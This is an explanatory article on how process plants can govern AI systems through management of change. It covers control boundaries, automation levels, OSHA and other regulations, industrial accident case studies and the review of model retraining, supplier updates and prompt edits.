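# Management of change and operator intervention for AI systems in operating safety-critical plants

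## Who controls a plant, and where AI fits in

Refineries, chemical works, gas plants, pipelines and nuclear stations divide control between people and automatic equipment. During design, engineers decide which valves a computer moves, which ones an operator moves, and which safety devices act regardless of what the computer or operator does. This documented division is the plant's *control boundary*. A plant changes it through management of change (MOC), a formal procedure for reviewing and authorising a change before it takes effect. AI systems complicate this arrangement because plants add them, and suppliers update them, years after the design is finished, and some of them take over decisions that the design gave to a person. The operators on shift then have to be able to notice what the AI system is doing, stop it if necessary, and keep the plant running without it.

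### One disturbance and the layers that answer it

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises, and a water-cooled condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. In this invented example, a column normally runs at 5 bar and its builder rated it for 10. One afternoon the flow of cooling water drops. The condenser can no longer condense vapour as fast as it forms, and the pressure rises by half a bar a minute.

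The distributed control system (DCS) responds first. This is the network of controllers and operator screens that runs the plant in normal operation. A transmitter sends the pressure reading to a controller, which compares it with a target value, the *setpoint*, and moves a valve to close the gap. The cycle repeats every second or so. Most such loops use the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula:

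u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(t)dt + Kd·de(t)/dt

Here e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, and u is the signal to the valve. The three terms respond to the current gap, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. An engineer chooses the constants Kp, Ki and Kd, and anyone who knows them can work out afterwards why the valve moved. The controller corrects most disturbances without anyone in the control room having to act.

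If the valve is already wide open, the pressure keeps rising, and at 6 bar the DCS sounds an alarm. The operator then has four minutes to read the screens, work out that cooling water is the cause, and start a standby pump or cut the steam before the next automatic action at 8 bar. People are slower than the equipment, but they can use information that no instrument supplies, such as a call from a maintenance crew that has just closed the wrong valve.

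At 8 bar the safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts off the steam without anyone's approval. The SIS has its own sensors, logic and valves so that one faulty transmitter does not disable both normal control and the emergency shutdown. If the SIS also fails, a relief valve opens at 10 bar and discharges the vapour to a flare or another safe place. A spring holds this valve shut, and it works without a computer. Engineers choose the alarm and trip values to suit the plant's *safe operating limits*, the documented ranges of pressure, temperature, flow and other variables within which people may run it.

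Sometimes all of these layers fail to stop an accident. In *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, Neve describes the Texas City refinery explosion of March 2005, in which a distillation tower overfilled with hydrocarbons and 15 workers died. Neve argues that an AI model tracking the plant's material balance in real time could have prevented the disaster by detecting that the level indicators disagreed with the tower's actual contents. Detection is plausible, since the calculation is inflow minus outflow. But prevention would also have required someone to see the warning, believe it over the level indicators and stop the feed, and Neve offers no test of whether that would have happened.

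### Commissioning and the control boundary

*Commissioning* is the testing and handover that bring a new or modified installation into operation. Crews check each control loop from transmitter to valve, simulate high readings to confirm that alarms and trips act at the right values, and rehearse the operating procedures. Rathwell and Williams (1996), in *Use of the Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture and Methodology in industry*, group three tasks at this stage: commissioning the production equipment, training the staff and checking their procedures, and testing the control system. All three depend on the same division of work between the operators and the DCS. Operators train for the jobs the design leaves to them, and programmers test the jobs it gives to the DCS. If a job is reassigned partway through this work, it can end up with no trained operator and no tested program.

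The decision comes earlier, in preliminary engineering. Rathwell and Williams give the example of a tank with a pump that has to start and stop every five minutes. The designers decide that an operator will not run the pump by hand, so they add instruments to sense the tank level and start the pump. Both the decision and the hardware appear on the piping and instrumentation diagram, the drawing that shows a plant's pipes, valves and instruments. Commissioning then proves that the arrangement works. At handover, the drawings, alarm lists, trip settings, procedures and staffing plan should all describe the same division of work between people and automation, which gives the plant a baseline for judging later changes.

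The idea of drawing this division as a line comes from the Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture (PERA), a method for planning an industrial enterprise from first concept to demolition. A consortium of ten process, control and computer companies began the work with Purdue University between 1989 and 1992. Theodore Williams directed the university's industrial control laboratory, and Gary Rathwell worked for the engineering contractor Fluor Daniel. Williams, in *The Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture and Methodology (PERA)*, describes three lines:

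- The *automatability line* marks the most that available technology could automate.
- The *humanizability line* marks the most that people could do, given the limits of their speed, strength, comprehension and range of vision.
- The *extent of automation line* lies between them and marks what the plant has actually automated, or plans to.

Management decides where to draw the extent of automation line. Williams writes that this decision is influenced by technology, economics, politics, custom, law and union rules.

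In later documents, Rathwell calls this the "line of automation" and applies it to AI. In PERA's *Risks of AI Interfaces in Process Plants*, he distinguishes two such lines. The first, between people and equipment, moves when a conveyor, a packaging machine or (in future) a humanoid robot that walks out and opens valves takes over physical work. The second, between people and control and information systems, is the one most AI systems affect. The position of both lines can vary within a company. For example, a firm might automate its production scheduling heavily and leave the start-up of a column to people.

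Advances in AI push the automatability line outwards even if the plant changes nothing. They are not enough reason to move the actual line, because on Williams's account technology is only one of the things management weighs. Rathwell points out in *Line of Maximum, Minimum and Actual Automation* that when the actual line does move, it affects people immediately. The slides of PERA's *Plant AI and Human Interfaces* conclude from this that if an operating plant makes a "simple" replacement of human activities by AI agents, its engineers should repeat the analysis and documentation they did during detailed engineering, procurement and construction.

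Taken literally, that would be excessive for a tool that predicts when a filter needs cleaning, and Rathwell sets no threshold below which a lighter review would do. He also says the line is important because most operating problems and errors occur at human interfaces, but he gives no figures for this. PERA's advice on AI is best read as the judgement of an engineer with more than 40 years in plant design, and it has no regulatory force. The definition is still useful because it lets a plant answer "how much should AI do here?" with a line that it can draw, date and sign.

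### Levels of automation

A dividing line between human and machine works well for tasks that belong wholly to one or the other. Many tasks are shared, and researchers and regulators use scales to describe how those are divided.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the functions that automation can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. On the distillation column, the pressure transmitter automates acquisition. A *soft sensor*, a model that estimates a quantity from other measurements, automates analysis and leaves the choice and the action to the operator. The PID loop automates all four stages for a single variable. The column therefore has no single level of automation. Parasuraman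 et al. also stress that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. An operator who used to choose the steam flow and now checks a computer's choice has a different job and needs different information.

A plant can use the four stages to describe what an AI system takes over, but it should not expect them to predict how well the operators will cope. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation in complex process control, report that human-factors models have been of little use in predicting performance there.

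The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a scale written specifically for AI, with five "notional" levels, in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. The table applies these levels to the column.

| NRC level | Division of work | On the distillation column |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | No AI in the system | PID loop, alarm and SIS |
| 1: Insight | AI assists people in ways that do not affect plant safety, security or control | A model forecasts energy costs for the month |
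| 2: Collaboration | AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control; a person vets them and carries them out | A tool recommends less steam; the operator enters the new value |
| 3: Operation | AI decides and acts, with human oversight | The AI system changes the steam flow; the operator watches |
| 4: Fully autonomous | AI operates, controls and adapts without reliance on human intervention or oversight | Nobody supervises the column |

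The control boundary moves between Levels 2 and 3, where the person goes from carrying out the action to supervising it. The NRC considers that higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny.

The plan also separates automation from autonomy. Automation follows rules written in advance. A reactor protection system, for example, acts when a measurement passes a defined limit. In an autonomous system, training on data determines when the system acts and what it does. By this definition the column's SIS belongs at Level 0, even though it shuts off the steam without human input. The distinction affects how engineers check a system. They can compare a trip setting of 8 bar with the value in a design document, but a trained model has no single number to look up, so they have to test it to learn how it behaves.

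None of this binds nuclear operators, because the NRC states its legal requirements in regulations, licences and orders, not in strategic plans. The NRC has since published another AI strategic plan, in September 2025, and in September 2026 it held a public workshop that covered progress on the regulatory and technical questions AI raises across the nuclear sector.

### Three kinds of AI system

For a process plant, the most useful way to sort AI systems is by how they touch the process.

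**Advisory tools** recommend actions, and a person carries them out. In an example from Neve, a cooling-water pump fails and the tool advises the operators on what to do and in what order.

**Learned controllers in closed-loop mode** write setpoints or commands to the control system themselves. A neural network trained on the column's operating history might send the DCS a new steam-flow setpoint every minute.

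**AI agents** use a learned model to choose and start actions without a human command for each one. PERA gives the example of an agent that monitors network traffic and might detect an intrusion and deal with it faster than a person could.

Plants have long used conventional closed-loop optimisation programs that adjust many setpoints at once, and Rathwell remarks that most operators could not match them. Controllers whose behaviour comes from training are new. Neve objects to them on principle, arguing that process control must be deterministic, that modern AI is probabilistic, and that a guess is unacceptable in a shutdown system, an interlock or a PID loop that handles high-pressure hydrocarbons. The objection fits large language models, whose engineers usually build some randomness into the output. It fits a trained controller less well, because a controller that is not retrained and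 does no random sampling always gives the same output for the same inputs. But it is uncertain whether that output is right when the plant enters a condition that the training data did not cover, and for an operator facing an upset, this uncertainty may be as bad as randomness.

Government advice also leans towards caution. In the voluntary guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies recommend limiting direct control by AI where no human is in the loop, and they add that language models "almost certainly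 should not" make safety decisions in these settings. According to CISA, predictive models typically run in the layers close to the process, from field devices up to site-wide supervision, while language models typically run on the business network, sometimes using data exported from the plant.

Agents are harder to place on the NRC's scale, which grades human supervision but not what a system may do. A controller that adjusts one steam valve and an agent with access to the whole DCS could both be at Level 3. Plants therefore also need to describe a system's *control authority*: which variables it may change, within what limits, how fast and in which operating conditions. For the steam controller, this description fits on a page. An agent picks its own tasks, so unless somebody restricts it, its actual authority covers everything its accounts and network connections allow.

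### When software moves the boundary

In the 1996 example, taking control of the pump away from the operator required a level sensor and a new symbol on a drawing. Hardware changes like this tend to be easy to notice. Someone had to buy and install the parts, and anyone walking past the tank could see the result.

An AI system can shift the same boundary without any of that. For example, the column's advisory tool might recommend steam flows for a year while the operators enter them by hand. The supplier then issues an update with an option to apply recommendations automatically, and an engineer switches it on, perhaps for a short-staffed night shift. The tool has gone from Level 2 to Level 3. The column, valves and transmitters are unchanged, and the screens may look the same apart from one small indicator. The operating procedure still requires the operator to enter the steam flow.

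A plant can face a version of this problem without setting out to buy AI. CISA and its partners report that some control devices now come with AI built in, and they expect future "intelligent devices" to include AI functions for engineering and modifying control. A supplier issuing a new release, or one engineer at a configuration screen, can then make the choice that Williams reserved for management, and the commissioning documents will still describe the old division of work.

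## How management of change works

The documents that managers sign at handover stay accurate only if someone corrects them each time the plant changes. Management of change assigns responsibility for those corrections and requires people to work out what a change will do before they make it. Each company writes its own procedure, but the steps are similar.

### One change from request to closure

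In hot weather, the cooling water for the hypothetical distillation column is warmer, so the column runs at about 5.8 bar instead of 5. Its 6-bar alarm then sounds several times a shift.

A shift supervisor fills in a *request* to raise the alarm to 7 bar and, so that operators keep the same time to respond, the SIS trip from 8 bar to 9. She states what will change, why, and for how long. Replacing a failed pressure transmitter with another that meets the same specification would be a *replacement in kind*, and the procedure would not apply. A new trip setting departs from the specification, so it counts as a change even though no equipment is physically altered.

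An engineer then supplies the *technical basis*. He checks the pressure records for the last three summers to confirm that warm water is causing the alarms. A fouled condenser would produce the same pattern, but the remedy would be to clean it.

In the *hazard review*, a small group works through the consequences. Pressure in the column can rise by half a bar a minute, so an alarm at 7 bar and a trip at 9 would still give operators four minutes between the two. But the relief valve opens at 10 bar, so the gap between it and the trip would shrink from 2 bar to 1. Commissioning tests showed that the pressure climbs another 0.8 bar after the steam stops, because the liquid keeps boiling for a while. After a trip at 9 bar, the pressure would reach 9.8, and a small transmitter error could then open the relief valve. The reviewers therefore reject the new trip setting. Raising only the alarm to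 7 bar would leave operators two minutes, too little to find the cause and start the standby pump. The group settles on an alarm at 6.5 bar, which gives operators three minutes.

The operations manager *authorises* the change. An engineer corrects the alarm list and *revises the operating procedure*, which told operators what to do "at 6 bar". Every shift and the instrument technicians receive *training*. Without it, a technician might find the alarm set at 6.5 bar during a routine check, take it for a mistake and put it back to 6 bar.

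In the *pre-startup safety review*, someone checks that the plant matches the paperwork. A technician feeds in a simulated pressure signal and confirms that the alarm sounds at 6.5 bar and the trip still acts at 8 bar. At *closure*, the revised documents replace the old ones and the file is archived. If the supervisor had wanted the new setting only for August, the form would have included an end date, and closing the change would have meant returning the alarm to 6 bar.

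### What US law requires

US law requires much of this. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, in 1992. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, under the title *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. With some exceptions, the rule applies to processes that involve a listed chemical at or above a threshold quantity, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid.

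Paragraph (l) requires employers to have written procedures for managing any change in the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures of a process under the rule. The same goes for a change to the buildings or equipment that contain the process, if it affects the process. Before any change, the employer has to address five matters:

- the technical basis for the change
- its impact on safety and health
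- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period necessary for the change
- the authorisation it requires

The employer must also inform and train the operators, and any maintenance and contract workers whose tasks the change affects. The employer must update the operating procedures or the process safety information if the change makes them out of date. Process safety information is the plant's file on its chemicals, safe limits, drawings and safety systems.

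OSHA explained these choices in the preamble to its 1992 rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*. The draft rule had exempted replacements in kind without defining them. Exxon commented that the term should not mean the same brand and model number. It proposed defining it as a replacement that satisfies the design specification, and OSHA adopted this definition in substance. The exemption is therefore only as strict as the specification. Air Products and Chemicals argued that a change to an operating procedure deserved the same scrutiny as a change to piping, and OSHA added the word "procedures" to make this clear. Some commenters wanted to limit training to operators. OSHA refused because maintenance or contract workers who had not heard of a change might cause an accident by doing their jobs as they always had.

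The rule fits a plant that shuts down for modifications better than one that keeps running. Workers must be trained before the "start-up of the process or affected part of the process". Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, a pre-startup safety review must confirm that equipment matches its design, that procedures are adequate, that the employer has met the management-of-change requirements and that each operator has completed training. But an engineer can change an alarm setting, or the software behind it, while the column is full and running, and then there is no start-up to serve as a deadline. The review is also required only for new facilities and for modifications significant enough to change the process safety information, so an employer could reasonably conclude that a new alarm setting does not need one.

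Appendix C covers some of these gaps, but it is non-mandatory guidance. In it, OSHA advises employers to brief operators on changed procedures before making the change, whether or not the plant has shut down. The equipment changes it lists for review include "computer program revisions" and changes in alarms and interlocks. (An interlock automatically blocks or forces an action when a set condition is or is not met.) Operating instructions for computer-controlled processes should explain the software's logic, which may not otherwise be apparent to operators. OSHA says a checklist reviewed by one authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex change may need a formal hazard evaluation and approval from operations, maintenance and safety.

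OSHA's firmest advice in the appendix is about temporary changes, which it says have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent without control. It advises employers to set a time limit, monitor it, and use the procedure to confirm that equipment and procedures have returned to their original condition. Someone therefore has to check the column's alarm setting in September.

### Rules outside OSHA's

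IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in the process industries, requires engineers to analyse a proposed modification's effect on safety before making it. If the modification would affect safety, they must return to the earliest affected stage of the system's design and work forward again. This is stricter than paragraph (l), but it covers only the SIS, and most of a plant's control software runs in the distributed control system (DCS).

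The European Union's Seveso III Directive, which governs sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, requires operating companies to have procedures for planning modifications. Before making a modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the company must review its safety report, update it where necessary and inform the authorities of the updates. Under OSHA's rule, an employer can authorise the same change without notifying the agency.

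US pipeline rules do more than OSHA's paragraph (l) to involve the people at the controls. Under 49 CFR 192.631, a gas pipeline company must seek the participation of the control room or its management when planning significant hydraulic or configuration changes. For hazardous liquids, 49 CFR 195.446 requires the company to coordinate with control-room representatives when it plans and makes physical changes. Both rules require field staff to contact the control room when they make changes that affect its operations. Paragraph (l) gives process operators a right to be told about a change and trained in it, but no explicit role in planning it. That is a weakness in practice, since on the column it was the operators who knew how long the standby pump takes to start.

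### Accidents behind the procedure

OSHA called management of change one of the most important parts of a process safety programme because many of the accidents it had reviewed followed a change. It gave the example of the accident at Flixborough, a chemical works in England.

In 1974 the Flixborough plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a row of six reactors. Staff found a crack in the fifth, removed it and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe so that production could continue. They sketched the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody calculated the forces the pressurised liquid would exert on the bent pipe and the flexible joints at its ends. About two months later, on 1 June, the pipe failed and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people. Asking for a technical basis would have exposed the missing calculation, but the plant had no works engineer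 at the time, so it is uncertain whether anyone on site could have judged the answer.

The change at Flixborough included a new piece of pipe that could be inspected. *Management of Change*, a bulletin the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) issued in 2001, covers two accidents in which the step that killed or injured people was instead a decision about how to operate existing equipment.

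The first was at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in November 1998. A storm cut the power to a coking unit, which turns heavy oil into lighter products and solid coke. One drum was about 7 per cent full of hot, tarry oil, and the pipe leading into it plugged as it cooled. The supervisor knew that a partly filled drum had caused trouble in 1996. An internal investigation had then recommended written procedures for such drums, but nobody had completed them. The bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the outside of the drum read about 230 °F, compared with 800 °F for a typical full drum, so he and the operators concluded that it was safe to open. The core was still hot, insulated by the tar around it. When the drum was opened, vapour poured out and ignited, killing six people. According to CSB, a heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the contents needed weeks to cool.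 The unit had been down for about 37 hours, so there was time to ask an engineer.

The second accident, at CONDEA Vista's detergent chemicals plant in Baltimore in October 1998, began with a planned change about three months earlier, when the plant replaced a powdered catalyst, aluminium chloride, with aluminium, which was denser. The reactor's mixer could not keep the aluminium suspended, and sludge blocked the outlet. A chemist and an engineer recommended dissolving the sludge with water, although they knew the two reacted and gave off heat. They went home after the temperature appeared to settle, but the sensor was in a stagnant pipe and did not show the reactor's true temperature. Two supervisors then agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam. The written instruction to the night shift was one line long and did not say "short". The night shift injected steam continuously, and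 the reactor exploded, injuring four people.

CSB concluded that companies should apply management of change to abnormal situations and departures from standard operating conditions as well as to new equipment. This is sound advice, but operators deal with small abnormalities every day, far more often than a plant replaces a catalyst, and sending all of them to a review team would overwhelm it. Under OSHA's appendix, operators may adjust the process freely within its established limits, and operation outside them requires review. This partly solves the problem, but it works only if someone has written limits for the situation, and Equilon had none for a partly filled drum.

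### A new control system at Bayer CropScience

The 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience in Institute, West Virginia, is the most similar of these cases to the introduction of AI, because the company had just replaced the system operators used to run the plant. The unit made the insecticide methomyl. Waste solvent containing some methomyl went to a pressure vessel called the residue treater, where heat broke the methomyl down. This breakdown released more heat, so the vessel had to start with clean solvent at about 135 °C, which would dilute incoming methomyl and make it decompose before much could accumulate. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot enough and circulating.

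According to CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), Bayer restarted the unit that August after installing a new Siemens DCS and a new residue treater. At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator began feeding waste into the treater while it was nearly empty and unheated. Methomyl built up to at least 40 per cent of the contents, although the design called for about 0.5 per cent. A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a common fault, and sent two colleagues to look. The vessel exploded about eight minutes later, and both men died of their injuries.

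Bayer had used its management-of-change programme to replace the old vessel, and the new vessel played no part in the explosion, but the new control system did. Bayer had given its operators formal training when it installed the same DCS on a neighbouring unit in 2007. Managers assumed that this experience would carry over to methomyl, a more difficult process, and left operators to decide how much practice they needed. The new screens used different units for some variables, so the operators taped conversion sheets to the console. They had not made all the sheets by the night of the explosion, and one operator told investigators that at first "we were pretty much guessing" about the solvent ratio. The operators could change several variables at once on the old system but changed them one at a time on the new one, and they needed at least three of the five process screens to run some equipment.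 They had asked for overview displays, but these were not ready.

The pre-startup safety review should have caught much of this. Reviewers ticked "yes" when asked whether adequate operating procedures existed, although the operators were working from an unsigned draft with no instructions for the new DCS. They also missed that one valve was absent and another was broken. Bayer had involved operators in designing the new displays, but not directly in this review.

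The table separates the contributions of the control-system project from the other factors that CSB examined.

| Factor | Connection with the new control system | Part in the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate operator training | Direct | A listed cause; operators were slower to recognise the upset |
| Controls not fully tested, tuned or calibrated | Direct | A listed cause; contributed to methomyl staying dissolved and reaching the treater |
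| Minimum-flow interlock bypassed | Direct: programmers left it bypassed | Allowed feed without circulation or mixing |
| Minimum-temperature interlock bypassed | Partial: an old habit, made easier by open supervisor logins | Removed a critical protection |
| Missing and broken valves | None, but the pre-startup review missed them | Upset the solvent balance |
| No solvent fill or heating; missed samples | None | Let concentrated methomyl accumulate undetected |
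| Poor shift handovers | None | Day shift did not know the treater was filling |
| Error in the heating and cooling logic | Direct: an undocumented change | Judged not to be a cause |

The temperature interlock shows how a temporary change becomes permanent. The treater's heater could reach only about 130 °C, a few degrees short of the required temperature. To get through start-up, some operators bypassed the interlock and let the reaction supply the remaining heat, which had worked with a vessel full of hot solvent. The new DCS required a password to bypass the interlock. Operators did not have one, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could use their access. A 2005 hazard analysis had assumed that the interlocks would be working, and the change review for the new DCS also lacked a hazard analysis that considered bypassing them.

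It is hard to say whether a better-managed control-system change would have prevented the explosion. CSB judged that fully trained operators might have recognised the upset much sooner. It was more confident about the shift handovers, concluding that the accident most likely would not have happened if the crews had done them properly. The new control system made the unit harder to run on a night when its operators were already dealing with faulty equipment and a dangerous shortcut.

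### Changes that nobody recognises

Bayer knew that it was changing its control system but reviewed the change badly. The error in the heating and cooling logic was a different kind of failure, because nobody had recorded the change that caused it, so no reviewer had a chance to catch it. During the upgrade, someone altered the way the DCS switched the treater from heating to cooling. As a result, both flow valves closed at the changeover, and circulation stopped about 12 minutes before the explosion. CSB and Bayer both concluded that full circulation could not have stopped the reaction by then.

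The procedure's main weakness is that it starts only when somebody recognises a change. At Equilon, the supervisor and operators were trying to empty a drum and had no reason to think of that as a change requiring a form and a review. CSB recommends defining safe limits for process conditions and training staff to recognise significant departures from them. This helps staff notice changes in temperature and pressure, but not a change in who or what is making the decisions, because every reading can stay within its limits while control passes from a person to a program.

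The wording of the US rule reflects the same assumption. Two of the five matters in paragraph (l) concern the "proposed change", which implies that someone has proposed it. Only the non-mandatory appendix advises employers to have ways to *detect* changes. When an engineer switches the column's advisory tool to automatic, the plant must still review the change, but nobody will open a request unless someone recognises that steam control has passed from the operator to the tool.

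## Which changes to an AI system need a review

Under PERA, any change in the line of automation after start-up must go through the plant's own management-of-change process. Switching the column's advisory tool to automatic is such a change, so an engineer needs to open a request before making it.

PERA's rule misses some changes, however. Suppose the plant has approved an AI system to control the steam, and later doubles the range in which it may do so. The system still makes the same decision, so the line of automation does not move, but a wrong decision can now do more harm. Retraining does not move the line either, but it can change every decision the system makes.

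### Using a permission and granting one

OSHA's guidance that operators may adjust a process freely within its limits can also be applied to AI systems. Suppose the column's documented limits for steam are 8 and 12 tonnes an hour. An operator who raises the flow from 10 to 10.5 does not need to file a change request. If the plant has reviewed an AI system and authorised it to set the steam between 9 and 11, the same adjustment by the system doesn't require a request either. Otherwise, a controller that writes a setpoint every minute would generate 720 requests in a twelve-hour shift. But giving the system that permission is a change that needs a review, and so is every later extension of it.

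OSHA's rule covers changes to procedures, and the column's procedure tells the operator to enter the steam flow. Having an AI agent enter it instead is therefore a change under the rule, even if the steam stays between 8 and 12 and the column responds the same way whoever moves the valve. The text in the eCFR also requires procedures to assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators, so a plant that gave emergency shutdown to an AI agent would be rewriting a part of the procedure that the law specifically requires.

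The permission also needs a review because engineers usually write limits for one variable at a time. An operator might adjust one or two variables in an hour, but an agent could move ten in a minute and reach a combination that nobody has ever run, with every variable inside its own limit. Even if each of the ten had only three settings, there would be 59,049 (3¹⁰) combinations. Reviewers therefore have to consider how fast the system may act and which variables it may move together.

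A workable rule is to open a review when a change alters any of the following:

- who makes a decision or carries out an action
- the system's control authority
- how the system arrives at its output, for example through new training, code or instructions
- the staffing, equipment or process conditions that the last review assumed

PERA's rule covers the first item. OSHA's guidance supports much of the rest, since its examples of change include computer program revisions, new raw materials, different production rates and unavailable equipment.

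### Common changes and how to treat them

The table applies this rule to an AI system that controls or advises on the column's steam. OSHA's rule does not mention AI, so the answers are engineering judgements that go further than the legal text. A model that only forecasts monthly energy costs would not need most of these reviews.

| Event | Review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system moves the steam setpoint within its approved range | No | The plant has already reviewed this authority |
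| Staff reinstall the identical model after a server fails | No, if they confirm the version and settings | This is a replacement in kind |
| Retraining on new data | Yes, unless an approved plan covers it | The system may respond differently to the same readings |
| Supplier's model update | Yes, before installation | The plant may not know what the supplier changed |
| Edited prompt or tool list | Yes; a checklist may be enough for small wording changes | The prompt affects what an agent chooses, and the tool list determines what it can do |
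| New write access | Yes, with a hazard review | The system can now move something that nobody assessed |
| Wider limits | Yes, with a hazard review | A wrong output can push the process further |
| Switch from advisory to closed-loop mode | Yes, with a hazard review | The control boundary moves |
| New operating condition, such as a different feed | Yes, before the system runs in it | The training data and tests may not cover it |
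| Fewer operators per shift | Yes, even if the software stays the same | The last review assumed that someone would be free to take over |

A *prompt* is the set of written instructions that a language model receives with its task, and a *tool list* names the functions an agent may use, such as reading a trend or writing a setpoint. Both are easy to edit. If an engineer adds "keep steam use as low as possible" to the prompt, the agent's access and limits stay the same, but it might now hold the column near its lower steam limit all night. This is similar to changing the constants in a PID controller, except that nobody can calculate the effect from a formula. For a corrected spelling mistake, recording the edit and rerunning a fixed set of test cases should be enough.

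Supplier updates are difficult to review because the plant sees the result of a change but not the reasons for it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warns of "silent logic shifts", in which a retrained model behaves differently with no clear record of the change. It recommends putting only approved updates into service, testing them first on known cases, and recording the model version, training data and input behind an output. ISACA's examples come from fraud detection and similar work, where someone can often correct a bad decision the next day. A plant has less time, so it also needs a contract that lets it refuse an update and keep running the old version, especially if the model runs on the supplier's computers.

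Some systems may need to change modes often, rather than switch to closed-loop mode once. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI in critical infrastructure may have to move between different modes of human oversight as conditions change. A plant cannot hold a meeting for each change, but it can review the arrangement for switching once, including who may switch modes, in which operating conditions, and how the operators will know the mode has changed. A switch that follows this arrangement then needs no further review.

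Plants may overlook staffing changes because a different department often makes them. Suppose a plant installs the steam controller in March and cuts the night shift from three operators to two in October. If the procedure for losing the controller needs one person at the console and two outside, the night shift can no longer carry it out. PERA notes that plants have managed large staff reductions over several decades because the cuts were gradual, which left time to adapt procedures and training. Rathwell expects faster adoption of AI to increase the risk of having too few people in an emergency.

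### Wider limits on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing widened the limits of a flight-control program on its 737 MAX airliner without properly reassessing the hazard. The program, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed fixed rules and involved no AI. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for high speeds, but after flight tests in 2016 extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety assessment Boeing gave the US aviation regulator stated a limit of 0.6 degrees, while the finished aircraft allowed 2.5 degrees each time MCAS acted.

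Boeing also removed a condition that had required high g-forces, so a false reading from one sensor could set MCAS off. MCAS could then activate again after the pilots had corrected it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the regulator certification documents detailing the revision, and that key certification engineers did not know about it. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of unintended MCAS activation had not reproduced the sensor failure, which would also have set off several other cockpit alerts.

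The larger limit was one of several causes, and Boeing had a sound aerodynamic reason for it. The column's engineers would probably also have a good reason for widening the steam range from 9–11 to 8–12 tonnes an hour. Reviewers would still have to work out how far a wrong output could then push the pressure, and whether one faulty transmitter could produce that output.

### Can a retrained model be a replacement in kind?

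A plant that retrains a model every month would save a lot of work if it could treat each new version like a replacement pressure transmitter. Whether this is possible depends on the design specification. A transmitter's data sheet lists its range, accuracy and response time, but for a model, someone first has to decide what the specification is.

Suppose a model predicts the column's pressure ten minutes ahead, and its specification allows an average error of 0.05 bar over 10,000 hours of plant records. The old model is wrong by 0.05 bar in every hour. The retrained model is wrong by 0.04 bar in 9,994 ordinary hours and by 3 bar in the six hours when the cooling water failed. Its average error is:

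(9,994 × 0.04 + 6 × 3) / 10,000 ≈ 0.042 bar

The retrained model meets the specification and scores better than the old one, but it is useless in the most important upset. If the specification covered only average error, the plant could install this model without review.

A better specification would set a separate error limit for each operating condition, including upsets. Whether engineers can check it thoroughly depends largely on the number of inputs. Three inputs with 100 values each make a million cases, which a computer can run quickly, but twenty inputs with only ten values each make 10²⁰, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion cases a second.

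A retrained model could be a replacement in kind if it has few inputs, does not change in service, and meets a specification that covers every condition in which it will run. Few models would qualify, and engineers would have to do most of a technical review to prove that one did, so it is safer to treat retraining as a change. A model that keeps learning while it runs is even harder to review, because there is no finished version to test before it acts. The plant would have to stop the learning or approve limits on it in advance.

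### Approving a set of changes in advance

Full reviews of monthly retraining would be expensive, and reviewers who see almost the same form twelve times a year may stop reading it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a way to avoid this. A manufacturer that applies to sell an AI-enabled device can include a *predetermined change control plan*. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should have three parts:

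- a *description of modifications*, which lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a *modification protocol*, which explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release updates
- an *impact assessment*, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

FDA's 2025 edition keeps these parts. The plan must stay within the device's intended use, so a manufacturer could not use one to turn software that assesses skin lesions into software that reads chest X-rays. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

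A plan for the column might allow monthly retraining of the steam controller if its inputs, output and range of 9 to 11 tonnes an hour stayed the same. Each new version would have to match the approved version's accuracy in normal running and respond acceptably to 40 recorded or simulated upsets, including a loss of cooling water. The plant would install a version only if it passed every test. For each version that passed, an engineer would sign the results, tell the operators and keep the previous version ready to restore. The plan would exclude new variables, wider limits, new feeds and any reduction in the operator's role.

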